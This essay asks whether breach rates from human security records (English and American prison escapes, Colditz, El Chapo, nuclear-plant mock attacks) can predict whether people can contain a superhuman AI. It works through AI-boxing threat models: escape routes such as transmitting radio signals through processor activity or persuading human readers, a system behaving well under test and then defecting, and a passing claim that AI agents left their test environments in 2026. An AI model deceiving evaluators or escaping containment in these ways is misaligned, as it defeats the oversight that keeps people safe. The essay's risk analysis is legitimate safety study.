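# Whether human-versus-human security records extrapolate to adversaries more capable than their defenders

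## The argument that no base rate applies

Containment means keeping a person or system within set limits when it may try to escape or act outside them. Prisons contain convicts. Guards at nuclear sites have the reverse task of keeping intruders out, and cipher designers try to keep a message from everyone who lacks the key. AI developers now try to contain new models. They measure what a model can do in a test environment, which is an isolated computer system, and try to make sure that nothing it does there affects the outside world. There are long records of how often determined opponents defeated the older kinds of security. People who study AI risk disagree about whether those records help predict how well people can contain an AI that plans better than its guards.

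A forecaster using such a record first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to count. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 5 of every 1,000 inmates in comparable prisons escape in a year, the base rate is 0.5%, and a forecaster asked about another such inmate would start there and adjust. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* cites a 1993 essay in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo judged that forecasting from past cases "is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than reasoning from the details of the case, if people do both with equal skill.

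A base rate also depends on which outcome is counted. A breach is any event, not only an escape, in which the contained or excluded party gets past the limits. *The El Chapo model of AI containment* (Said, 2023) gives the example of Lucky Luciano, a mob boss who controlled New York Harbor from a prison cell. His imprisonment would count as a success if only escapes were treated as breaches.

The last term, the capability gap, is how much better one side is than the other at finding, planning and carrying out moves in a given contest. The gap depends on the contest, since a chess grandmaster is far better than a prison guard at chess but perhaps no better at climbing a wall. Matched opponents are attackers and defenders drawn from the same range of human ability, with a gap near zero.

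### The argument in five steps

An early version of the dispute took place in an online discussion in 2010. One participant said that societies restrain intelligent agents in prisons all the time, and that the restraints usually work even though the prisoners may be smarter than the guards and often outnumber them. Another answered that the fair comparison was with the first prison, and asked how well it had worked. The reply was that an AI's cage would be nothing like a first prison, and that its guards could also be machines.

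The question about the first prison raises a good point about experience, since a new kind of containment has not yet learned from escapes the way a mature prison system has. The argument from unequal opponents is separate, and would stand even if the guards had centuries of practice.

1. A breach rate from past cases carries over to a new case only if the new case resembles them in whatever the chance of breach depends on.
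2. Every containment record has humans on both sides, and therefore roughly matched opponents.
3. The chance of a breach depends on the capability gap.
4. A superhuman system would face its guards across a gap larger than any in the records.
5. So no breach rate from the records applies to such a system.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) draws a similar distinction between two problems that arise when one party acts for another, according to a chapter summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. In the first, a backer who hires engineers to build an AI has to keep them loyal. Both parties are human, and companies have familiar tools for this, such as oversight and pay in shares. In the second, the engineers have to control the AI. Bostrom treats this as a new problem, for which the familiar tools may not work.

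The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny one of its premises. The premise that human opponents are roughly matched looks the most vulnerable. A state intelligence service that breaks into a small company, for example, is far more capable than its victim. How large the gaps in capability have been is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each security record.

The chance of breach plainly depends on the capability gap between attacker and defender for some barriers, but this is doubtful for others. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who felt that Bostrom had thought too little about pulling the plug, "if necessary by shutting down the power station". Planning ability cannot make a station deliver current once it has been shut down, though it might well affect whether anyone gets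 as far as shutting it down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a policy on the same idea, that defenders need not outsmart a superintelligent system if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical constraints it cannot get around. If some barriers work that way, their records against humans would carry over to more capable adversaries.

The size of the gap depends on who or what stands guard. The 2010 suggestion about machine guards implies that the relevant gap is between the contained system and the whole defence, including its software, and that this gap may stay small even when the gap between the system and an unaided human is enormous.

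### What a record without breaches can bound

Suppose that n opponents have tried to get through a barrier and all of them failed. Assume that the attempts were independent and that each had the same chance p of success. The chance of seeing no success at all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this expression equal to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

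The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With 95% confidence, the breach rate is below about 3% after a hundred attempts with no breach, and below about 0.3% after a thousand.

The rule's weak point is its assumption that every attempt had the same chance of success. Real opponents vary, so the rule bounds only the average success rate over the opponents who tried. Suppose a barrier has withstood 1,000 attempts, only ten of them by exceptionally able people. The upper bound is 0.3% for all 1,000 attempts and 26% for those ten alone. For a kind of opponent who has never tried, n is zero and the rule gives no bound.

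Freitas-Groff applies closely related arithmetic to human extinction, using as the reference class past inventions that people had reason to find threatening. None of them ended humanity. The longer list must have held about 81 inventions, judging by the published figures. If each had carried more than a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, the chance that none would do so was below 1%. Freitas-Groff also gives a central estimate of 0.61% per invention, found by starting with a weak assumption, equivalent to having already seen half an extinction and half a non-extinction, and updating it on the list. Freitas-Groff concedes that such estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody has observed a human extinction.

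Most people on both sides would grant that, against the same barrier, a more capable opponent never does worse than a less capable one. The human success rate is then a lower bound on the rate for any more capable opponent, but not an upper bound. If 5 out of 100 human attempts succeeded, the true human rate is probably at least 2%. The rate for a superhuman opponent is then probably at least 2% too, but it could just as well be 10% or 100%. If no human attempts succeeded, the true human rate could be zero, so the lower bound may be zero too.

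Failures therefore carry over to more capable adversaries better than successes do. Said's example is El Chapo, the Mexican drug lord, who kept running the Sinaloa cartel through surrogates while in prison, bribed "nearly everyone" there and eventually escaped. Said argues that the case proves a confined mind can do great damage through bribes and threats, and that a powerful AI with the potential to go wrong would need far more security than that prison, including at least extremely limited access and no open release of the model. In Said's judgement, the usual controls on access to AI in 2023 were far weaker than even the prison's. The prison limited El Chapo's outside conversations to a few people, while anyone on the internet could talk to an AI model. It barred inmates from reading the internet, most of which the models had already been trained on. There was also only one El Chapo, whereas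 anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it up. Said asks why a powerful AI should ever have weaker security than the American supermax prison that now holds El Chapo, which is a sensible question even if the supermax would not be enough.

Even using the human record as a floor needs care, because "never does worse" compares opponents who are alike in everything except capability. An AI in a test environment differs from a human prisoner in other ways. It has no hands and no relatives nearby to help it, and its keepers can pause it, copy it and search its records. Some breaches that were easy for a human convict may be impossible for it.

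### Two slopes that look alike in the data

A toy model illustrates how much the ceiling could matter. In this model, the log-odds of a breach, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly with the capability gap, which is measured in arbitrary units, and the chance of a breach at gap 0 is 1%. The slope is the only free parameter, and the table compares slopes of 0.5 and 2.

| Capability gap | Chance of breach, slope 0.5 | Chance of breach, slope 2 |
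|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 36% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 80% |

Suppose the human records stop at a gap of 0.5, where the two lines predict breach rates of 1.3% and 2.7%. In a hundred attempts at that gap, the chance of exactly two breaches is 23% on the gentle slope and 25% on the steep one, so an analyst who saw two breaches would learn almost nothing about which line is right. Separating the lines with the usual reliability (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the steeper line) would take more than 500 attempts, all at the same gap and against the same barrier. Few security records contain so many comparable attempts. Yet at a gap of 3, the gentle line predicts a 4% risk of a breach and the steep line predicts 80%.

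The straight line is itself a generous assumption. The true curve could flatten once an opponent has used every move the barrier physically allows, or it could jump when an opponent discovers a kind of attack nobody had thought of. Records from capability gaps near zero could not show either change.

If AI capability grows gradually, developers will pass through the middle of the table before they reach the bottom, and they could address this problem by measuring the slope on the way. At a gap of 1, the predictions are 1.6% and 6.9%, and about 80 attempts would be enough to tell them apart. However, *Superintelligence 13* reports Bostrom's worry that a system able to plan would behave well while under test and wait, so developers cannot rely on observing its behaviour. Its good record would then reflect its strategy more than the strength of the barrier.

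### Moves that the defender cannot foresee

A defender with little data might instead try to think of every way out, test each one, and close those that work. This is reasonably effective against equally capable opponents, because defenders can think of roughly the same methods as attackers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that extrapolation from human adversaries fails against a smarter agent. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict them all.

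In a stronger form, the agent knows facts that its opponents lack and uses them in ways they would not recognise as a solution even if they saw the plan. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand running river water over the surfaces but could make no sense of the sketch, because they do not know the physics that makes it work.

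Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, such as domains small enough to search completely, where greater intelligence gains nothing. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe, for example, can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. Similarly, a novice baffled by a chess program's moves still knows that it will never reach out and knock the board over. So whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. Yudkowsky worries that a computer running an AI sits in the real world, which is a far richer domain than the game it is meant to play. In an example from Bostrom, retold in the IEET summary, a computer with no network connection might still transmit radio waves by shuffling electrons inside its own processors. A metal cage would block the signal, but someone has to think of that first.

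This helps the argument that no base rate applies, since it rules out one way a defender might have replaced the missing data. It does not show that the agent wins. Yudkowsky points out that an AI could be less competent than humans overall and still be unpredictable to them, because it searches where they do not look.

### Unknown is weaker than "it will fail"

The five-step argument concludes only that the records do not show the breach rate for a superhuman system. Many of the people who find it persuasive go on to make a much stronger claim, that containment will fail. Bostrom told Popular Science, in *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". That implies a breach rate close to 100%, which does not follow from the rate being unknown.

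At least four further claims are needed. The first is that the curve climbs steeply, with a slope of about 2 in the toy model, and does not level off. The second is that the barrier leaves open the channels a clever opponent could use. Bostrom argues for this directly: an AI is useless unless somebody reads its answers, so the reader is part of the barrier, and human beings are not secure systems. The third is that the system tries to get out, which depends on its goals. The fourth is that it has enough chances, which can make a breach likely even without a steep slope. At 4.3% per attempt, fifty independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one breach. But the attempts would hardly be independent if the guards switched the system off after catching the first.

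Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that some box could hold a superintelligence, although they are often taken to believe that none could. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that stopping an AI from affecting the world is not that hard. Developers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. But such an AI would be "safe, but useless", so their answer to the title question is "They won't." Their pessimism comes from this prediction about developers, which has held up fairly well, given that AI agents did leave their test environments in 2026. On this view, the breach rate depends on how much contact the box allows as well as on the capability gap, and with no contact it is close to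 zero whatever the gap. Where there is contact, *Resources for Chapter 6*, from the same collection, calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair", which is a much weaker claim than that it is certain to fail.

Yampolskiy and a co-author go further in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, arguing that the control problem has no solution for AIs able to improve themselves. They reason that control requires people to explain an AI's choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions, and that people can do none of this reliably with today's systems. The argument depends on whether control requires prediction. It does if the plan is to give the system wide freedom and step in when it is about to misbehave, but the builders of the concrete vault don't need to know what the computer inside is thinking.

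A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That question does seem open as far as the security records go. A reader who accepts all five steps should be unsure whether containment will hold, and equally suspicious of anyone who cites the records to show that it will.

### Whether the objection proves too much

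Every new case differs from past ones in some respect. A new prison, for example, has a different warden, floor plan and inmates. If any difference were enough to make a base rate inapplicable, nobody could forecast anything from experience.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing in the event determines which class is right. Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper that some version of the problem affects every interpretation of probability with enough content to guide action, not only the one that defines probability as frequency. Hájek's remedy is to treat all probability as conditional, so that a breach has a probability given a human prisoner in a modern prison, but no unconditional probability. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which condition to use. Narrowing the class until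 it fits the case exactly doesn't help either, because, as *The Specific Evidence Rule* points out, a class with a single member has lost the generality that made it useful. More data would help only in part, since the first superhuman AI would be an individual case. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

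This challenge fails, but only because of how the argument's first premise is worded. The premise covers only a difference in a particular variable, where there is reason to think that the outcome depends on that variable and the new case lies outside the range observed so far. A new warden's name does not qualify because escapes do not depend on it, and neither does a somewhat cleverer inmate, because prisons have held clever inmates before. A superhuman system qualifies if the capability gap lies outside the observed range and the barrier in question is sensitive to that gap. Pointing out that the new case involves AI is therefore not enough to dismiss a record.

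Hájek's point also counts against the literal conclusion that no base rate applies. Someone deciding whether to run a system needs some probability, and rejecting one reference class leaves others available. Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented" but gathers classes it might loosely belong to, among them past inventions, known extinction threats, product defects and the arrival of a newly intelligent species. The resulting starting estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side puts forward the class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that the spread is informative because it shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. Yudkowsky complains that people cite past cases to end a conversation, and the answer is that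 they should use them as a starting point.

One of those classes bears directly on the premise about matched opponents, because it records very unequal contests outside security. When humans reached new continents, they were far more capable than the large animals there, and many of those species died out. Across the cases of newly capable species that Freitas-Groff collects, the share of other species driven to extinction runs from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%, the highest average of any class used there to estimate extinction. The animals had no security measures, so this is hardly a containment record, and biological extinction may work quite differently.

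In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent critics of the superintelligence picture, reject that class. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and group it with electricity and the internet. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view as being that AI is a tool humans can and should keep under control, with no need for drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish traces the main disagreement to a figure in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which shows two views of the causal chain from rising AI capability to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They think people can keep limiting its power as its capability grows, which corresponds to a gentle slope in the toy model.

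*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes how Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at their reference class. It reconstructs their reasoning as a step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies", and from there to "AI is normal". The objection has some force for containment, because a gap between adversary and defender that widens slowly can still end up wider than any in the records. Slow widening does give defenders time, and a chance to test barriers against opponents of intermediate strength.

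## Prisons and prisoner-of-war camps

Most prisoners have little money and no help from outside, but a few have had rare skills, years to plan, or a criminal organisation working for them. If escape rates are higher in the second group, that supports the argument's third step, which is that the chance of a breach depends on the capability gap. If better custody can eliminate the difference, the records are stronger evidence than the argument implies, at least for adversaries within the human range.

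### Escapes in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) lists 14 escapes in England and Wales in the year to March 2026. The prisons held 87,342 people at the end of that year, according to the ministry's *Offender Management Statistics Bulletin, England and Wales Quarterly* (2026). That is about one escape for every 6,200 people held for a year.

The Ministry of Justice defines escape narrowly. Under its *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026), a prisoner must breach the secure perimeter of a closed prison or get away from an escort, and then either stay free for 15 minutes or commit an offence before recapture. The ministry separately counts prisoners who abscond, which means leaving open conditions, where they face no physical barrier. It also keeps separate counts of prisoners who fail to return from temporary release and those whom staff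 release by mistake, for example after misplacing a warrant or miscalculating a sentence.

| How the prisoner got out | Number, year to March 2026 | Per 100,000 prisoner-years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 14 | 16 | 4% |
| Abscond | 78 | 89 | 23% |
| Failure to return | 51 | 58 | 15% |
| Release in error | 192 | 220 | 57% |

More than half of these departures were mistakes by staff in which, as far as anyone knows, the prisoner played no part. The true number is probably higher, since late reports raised the previous year's figure from 258 to 312. If the ministry believes that a prisoner engineered the release, say by taking another prisoner's identity, it counts the case as an escape. It would therefore count an undetected deception as a staff mistake.

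All 14 escapes were from escorts rather than prisons. Escapes from prisons have not exceeded four in any year since 2004–05. Private contractors made 589,420 escorted journeys in the latest year, during which 11 prisoners escaped, or about one for every 54,000 journeys.

Category A, the highest security category, is for prisoners whose escape would be highly dangerous and for whom "the aim must be to make escape impossible". Two of them have escaped in the last 29 years. The prisons held roughly 1,000 such people at a time, so the rate was about 7 escapes per 100,000 prisoner-years, less than half of last year's rate for all prisoners. One of the two was John Anslow, whom masked men freed from a prison van in January 2012.

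This record would look worse if it started earlier. In September 1994 six men, five of them IRA members, broke out of a special secure unit at Whitemoor prison with smuggled guns. Four months later three men left Parkhurst prison using a key they had made. Official inquiries followed, and the prison service tightened security considerably. The near-absence of Category A escapes since then suggests that the tightening worked, although the Northern Ireland peace process also removed some of the most capable escapers from English prisons.

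The same prisons are far worse at stopping communication than at stopping escapes. In the latest year, staff found mobile phones 11,916 times, which is once for every seven prisoners and about 850 times for every escape. Breaches other than escapes are therefore routine, and a prisoner with a phone can give orders to people outside.

### American figures

The American numbers are older and use a looser definition. Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape?* (2001) cites official counts of 14,305 state prisoners who escaped or went absent without leave in 1993 (1.8% of the state prison population) and 6,530 in 1998 (0.6%). The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Summary of Sentenced Population Movement 2023*, a form that states fill in, defines escapers as prisoners who disappeared from inside the facility's boundaries, and those absent without leave as prisoners who disappeared while outside them,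 for example on work release.

*Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (Culp, 2005) estimated that about 1.4% of prisoners escaped each year between 1988 and 1998, and about 3% at some point in their term. A survey of prison systems reported in Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down* found 5,793 escapes in 1991, well under half the official total for 1993. Differences in what the states counted probably explain most of the gap.

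Current national escape rates for the US are hard to find. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025) gives a prison population of 1,254,200 but excludes escapes and unauthorised absences from its count of releases. The criminologist Bryce Peterson estimates over 1,000 escape incidents a year (reported by GPB) among the nearly 2 million people held in prisons, jails and other facilities, or roughly 0.05%. The English figure is 0.16% when absconds and failures to return are added to escapes, so the two countries' rates are probably not very different today.

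### How prisoners get out

Most escapers have little or no security to defeat. Culp found that 88.5% of American escapes were from minimum-security facilities. *Escapes from Federal Custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (McKendy, Biro and colleagues, 2023) examined all 56 escapes from Canadian federal institutions over four years and found that 89% were from minimum security. Most of these people walked off the site, sometimes climbing a fence. CBS News' *Prison escapes in America* found 381 recorded escapes in Montana over five years, all but three from unsecured facilities. Every federal escape covered in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Federal prison escapes an issue* was from a minimum-security camp, and some of the camps had no fence. A former federal case manager told the paper that "anybody can escape from any camp any minute of any day".

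Even prisoners from stricter prisons often escape while already outside the walls. Lyons (1997), in *Inmate Escape Incidents 1992-1996*, counted 71 escapers in New York State, a quarter of them from medium- or maximum-security prisons. But 87% of all the escapers had been in minimum-security facilities or on work details outside the perimeter, which leaves about nine people who escaped from secure custody in five years.

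The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Annual Escape Report* (2006) lists 57 escapes from institutions and camps between 2003 and 2005, of which 52 were from camps or minimum-security units. Thirty people escaped from the camps in about 12,500 prisoner-years, a rate of 0.24 per 100 prisoner-years. Nobody escaped from the units holding only prisoners at the highest security level in about 70,000 prisoner-years. By the rule for records without breaches, the true rate in those units was probably below 0.0043 per 100 prisoner-years, less than a fiftieth of the camps' rate.

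The remaining escapes are difficult to divide between staff error, staff complicity and defeated barriers, because one escape often involves all three. In May 2025, ten men got out of the Orleans Parish jail in New Orleans through a hole behind a toilet. Corrections1 reports that inmates had jammed cell doors every day for 60 days beforehand, and prosecutors charged a maintenance worker with shutting off the water to help the men escape. That same month, Grant Hardin, a former police chief serving time for murder, walked out of an Arkansas prison in a fake uniform he had coloured with marker pens, with a badge cut from the lid of a can. He had prepared the disguise on an outdoor kitchen dock that staff had let inmates use unsupervised.

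Staff can also misjudge a prisoner long before the escape. In 45% of the Canadian cases, they had placed the prisoner at a lower security level than the risk assessment recommended. This suggests that misjudgement played a part, but McKendy and colleagues did not compare escapers with similar prisoners who stayed, and such placements may be common among those prisoners too.

Known staff complicity in escapes seems to be rare. Jeff Mellow, a criminologist who studies escapes, called staff help "super rare" in a TIME quotation reproduced in the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *An Alabama Correctional Officer Helped a Murder Suspect Escape* (2022). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quick Facts* for fiscal year 2023 reports that none of the people sentenced for federal escape offences received the longer sentence that applies to officers who help. This evidence covers only help that investigators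 found and proved, and most prisoners could not afford to buy any.

### Colditz

During the Second World War, the German army used Colditz, a castle in Saxony, to hold Allied officers who had already escaped from other camps. This concentrated in one place men who could pick locks, forge papers and sew German uniforms, and who had years to work on escaping. Each nationality appointed an escape officer to keep one group's plan from wrecking another's. MI9, a British intelligence branch, sent maps and money hidden in parcels, and prisoners bribed guards with cigarettes and chocolate from the Red Cross.

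By the usual count, the prisoners made more than 300 escape attempts, and about 30 men got home. The exact number depends on whether one includes officers who escaped from hospitals or during transfers, about half of the total. If the castle held an average of 250 to 500 prisoners over four and a half years, between 1.3 and 2.7 per 100 got home each year. Getting home is much harder than staying free for 15 minutes, and many others got out of the castle before the Germans caught them.

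The guards, who outnumbered the prisoners for much of the war, learned from each attempt. They held several roll calls a day, buried microphones to detect tunnelling, closed each route they found, and kept a museum of captured equipment to train their staff. The prisoners adapted too. Dutch officers filled gaps at roll call with dummies in military coats. In January 1942 Airey Neave and the Dutch officer Tony Luteyn walked out through the guardhouse dressed as German officers.

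Most of the successes came in 1941 and 1942, and the last British officers to get home from inside the castle left in October 1942. The men still there were no less skilled and had more practice, so a plausible explanation for the decline is that the guards had learned. Other explanations are that the Germans moved most of the other nationalities out in 1943, and that the Allies stopped encouraging escape after the Germans murdered fifty recaptured airmen from another camp in 1944.

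Distance prevented successful escapes better than any of these measures. Canada held more than 30,000 German prisoners, and the pilot Franz von Werra is generally named as the only one who escaped and got back to Germany during the war. He escaped in early 1941 by crossing into the United States, then still neutral. Many of the others were presumably as capable as the officers at Colditz, but they would have had to cross an ocean to get home.

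### Guzmán in two countries

Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, had perhaps more outside resources than any other prisoner. In January 2001 he escaped from Puente Grande, a Mexican maximum-security prison, by most accounts in a laundry cart that a guard pushed out. Authorities arrested dozens of the prison's staff, including its director. According to Said, Guzmán also ordered the murder of a guard who had tried to thwart him.

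After recapturing Joaquín Guzmán in 2014, Mexico put him in Altiplano, its most secure prison. His associates bought land nearby and dug a tunnel about 1.5 kilometres long that came up under the shower in his cell, the one area the camera did not cover. The tunnel had lighting, ventilation and a motorcycle on rails. He escaped through it in July 2015.

Marines caught him again six months later, and Mexico extradited him to the United States in January 2017. He spent the next two years in near-total isolation in a Manhattan jail and then went to the federal supermax in Colorado, from which nobody has escaped since it opened in 1994. American custody differed from Mexican custody in two ways that had mattered before: he had hardly any contact with people he could bribe, and his organisation could not easily dig up the surrounding land.

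The comparison has the advantage of involving the same prisoner, but it is statistically weak. Guzmán escaped twice in about ten years in Mexican prisons and has not escaped in almost ten years in American custody. If both countries' prisons had been equally hard for him to escape, there would be a one in four chance that both escapes happened in Mexico. The details of the two escapes are much stronger evidence of a real difference in custody than this arithmetic is. However, Guzmán is also older now, and his cartel has split into warring factions.

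### Reading the gradient

Side by side, the rates look like a steep gradient.

| Prisoners | Escapes | Prisoner-years | Escapes per 100 prisoner-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, highest security level, 2003–05 | 0 | about 70,000 | probably below 0.0043 |
| England and Wales, all prisoners, 2025–26 | 14 | about 87,000 | 0.016 |
| California camps, 2003–05 | 30 | about 12,500 | 0.24 |
| Colditz (reached home) | about 30 | 1,100 to 2,300 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
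| Guzmán in Mexico | 2 | about 10 | 20 |
| Guzmán in the United States | 0 | about 10 | probably below 26 |

Motivation explains some of this gradient. The number of escapes per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and only the success rate measures the barrier. At Colditz about one attempt in ten ended with a man getting home. If English prisoners were equally successful, 140 attempts a year would produce the 14 recorded escapes, and the whole difference between the two escape rates would come from how often prisoners tried. The Colditz officers had good reason to try more often. They regarded escape as a duty, and the Geneva Convention limited the punishment to thirty days' confinement, whereas the average American federal sentence for escape is 14 months, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The Canadian study excluded failed attempts, as escape statistics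 usually do, so the success rate per attempt in ordinary prisons is mostly unknown.

Custody assignments have the opposite effect, because officials put the most dangerous and resourceful prisoners behind the strongest barriers. This partly hides any tendency for more capable prisoners to escape more often, and can even reverse it, as with Category A prisoners, who escape less often than everyone else. Their record does not show that skill and resources do not help.

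California's escape rates are some evidence that how prisoners are held affects escapes more than differences in ability among ordinary prisoners do. Escapes from the state's community-based programmes fell from 10 per 100 people in 1985 to 0.1 in 2005, and the rate for men in camps fell from 1.7 to 0.3. Prisoners are very unlikely to have become that much less able in twenty years. However, the state may have become more careful about whom it sent to these programmes and camps, which would again be a selection effect.

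The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Kim and Mellow, in *Analysis of “Powder Keg Theory” in State Escape Statutes*, cite a finding that a national newspaper over-reported escapes involving elaborate plans or violence between 2006 and 2010. Colditz and Guzmán are famous because of successful escapes. A fair test would include all the rich or highly skilled prisoners who never got out, most of whom have had no books written about them.

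Even after these corrections, breach rates probably rise with the abilities and resources of the prisoners. Accounts of the escapes are better evidence for this than the rates, since a prisoner without money or allies could not have had the Altiplano tunnel dug. Better custody can probably offset much of the rise. We can't use either finding to estimate how often a superhuman opponent would escape. Nobody has measured the gap between Guzmán and his guards, and his advantage lay far more in money, violence and organisation than in intelligence. The officers held at Colditz are a closer match for an opponent who is good at planning, but they were about as clever as their guards.

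The record also has the least data where it would be most useful, on prisoners who are especially good at escaping. Guzmán's ten years in American prisons give only the loose bound in the table. The bound from California's high-security inmates is much tighter, but it applies to an average prisoner, who may never have tried to escape.

### Recapture

Prisons can tolerate some escapes because the police usually recapture the escapees. In the Canadian study, the median time at large was two and a half days. Over 92% were recaptured in a study of 611 American inmates involved in escapes in 2009, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow*. California had caught 99% of the 20,111 people who escaped between 1973 and 2005. In the mass escape from the German camp Stalag Luft III in March 1944, which preceded the murders, 76 airmen got out through a tunnel and all but three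 were caught.

Society outside the prison also helps contain escapers. An escaper is one person in one place who needs food, shelter and papers, and has far fewer resources than the people searching. Escapers can still do irreversible harm. Gonzalo Lopez, a convicted killer who escaped from a Texas prison bus in 2022 after a series of security lapses, murdered a family of five while on the run, according to CBS News.

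Recapture also becomes less reliable as the escaper's resources grow. Guzmán stayed free for thirteen years after his first escape, and in that time he built the Sinaloa cartel into one of the world's largest drug-trafficking organisations.

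## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and the case for layered defences

No armed group is publicly known to have assaulted an operating American nuclear power plant, so a breach rate can't be calculated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, stages mock attacks instead. Unlike a prison service, the organiser of a mock attack can choose how capable the opponents are, so the results depend heavily on that choice.

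### Writing down the attacker

A design basis threat is the written description of the attacker that a guarded site must be able to defeat. The current American text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section, describes well-trained people who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may come as one group or several, by land or water, with automatic weapons, explosives and a vehicle bomb. An employee may help them by disabling alarms. The text also includes a cyber attack. The number of attackers is secret, but POGO, a watchdog group, told the Senate in 2002 that it was then three. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a tougher design basis threat the following year.

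The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains how the agency sets the level. Its staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks and considered tactics that potential attackers had used, discussed or trained for. The commissioners then chose the largest adversary they thought private guards could reasonably defend against. The assumed attacker is therefore based on a record of human attacks and limited by what human guards can do with the weapons the law allows them.

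The NRC leaves any larger attack to the government. Plants need no active defence against aircraft, because that would take military weapons. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) also exempts plants from designing against attacks by a hostile state. The agency declined to plan for the worst case because there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks someone could imagine.

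### A force-on-force exercise

In a force-on-force exercise, a team with simulated weapons attacks a plant while its guards defend it. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, each plant had an inspection with two such exercises every three years.

As the NRC described the process in 2026, inspectors first spend a week at the plant. They tour the site, study its defensive plan and use a mock-up to talk through possible attacks. With advice from serving members of the military's Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at the weak points they found. The mock attackers turn these into a detailed plan and spend the next two weeks rehearsing it. Meanwhile, the plant's managers can object to anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

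The inspectors then return for the exercise. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and fields a second force to fight the mock attackers, with laser equipment to register hits. The attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain the cooling water from spent fuel. If they simulate destroying the whole set, the defence has failed and the exercise is rated ineffective. If the guards stop them after they destroy only part of it, the result is marginal. The result is indeterminate if something spoiled the test, such as the guards winning with methods outside the site's defensive plan.

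The nuclear industry supplies the mock attackers. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, manages one of the two teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

### How often the attackers win

The NRC counted 33 exercises in 2025 and rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The two defeats give a rate of 6%, but with so few exercises the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%. Attackers won eight exercises between 2018 and 2025, a rate of about 3% if the agency ran about 33 a year.

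Plants did much worse in the 1990s. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by Congress's auditors, covered 80 evaluations between 1991 and 2001. In 29 of them (36%), the attackers won at least one exercise. In 2025, this happened in at most 2 of 18 inspections (11%).

Critics usually quote a higher number for the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 27 defeats at the 57 plants tested by 1998. In a letter to a congressman, the NRC (1999) confirmed that evaluators had found weaknesses at 27 plants, but wrote that only some of these involved attackers reaching vital equipment. According to POGO, David Orrik, an NRC specialist who worked on the tests, supported the critics, telling Congress that the mock attackers had simulated sabotaging a target set in 46% of tests.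 These numbers are difficult to reconcile with GAO's, since 27 defeats in the first 57 evaluations would leave only two in the remaining 23. Either the plants improved very quickly or people were counting different things. A defeat did not amount to a meltdown, because the exercises ended at the target set and gave operators no chance to restore cooling.

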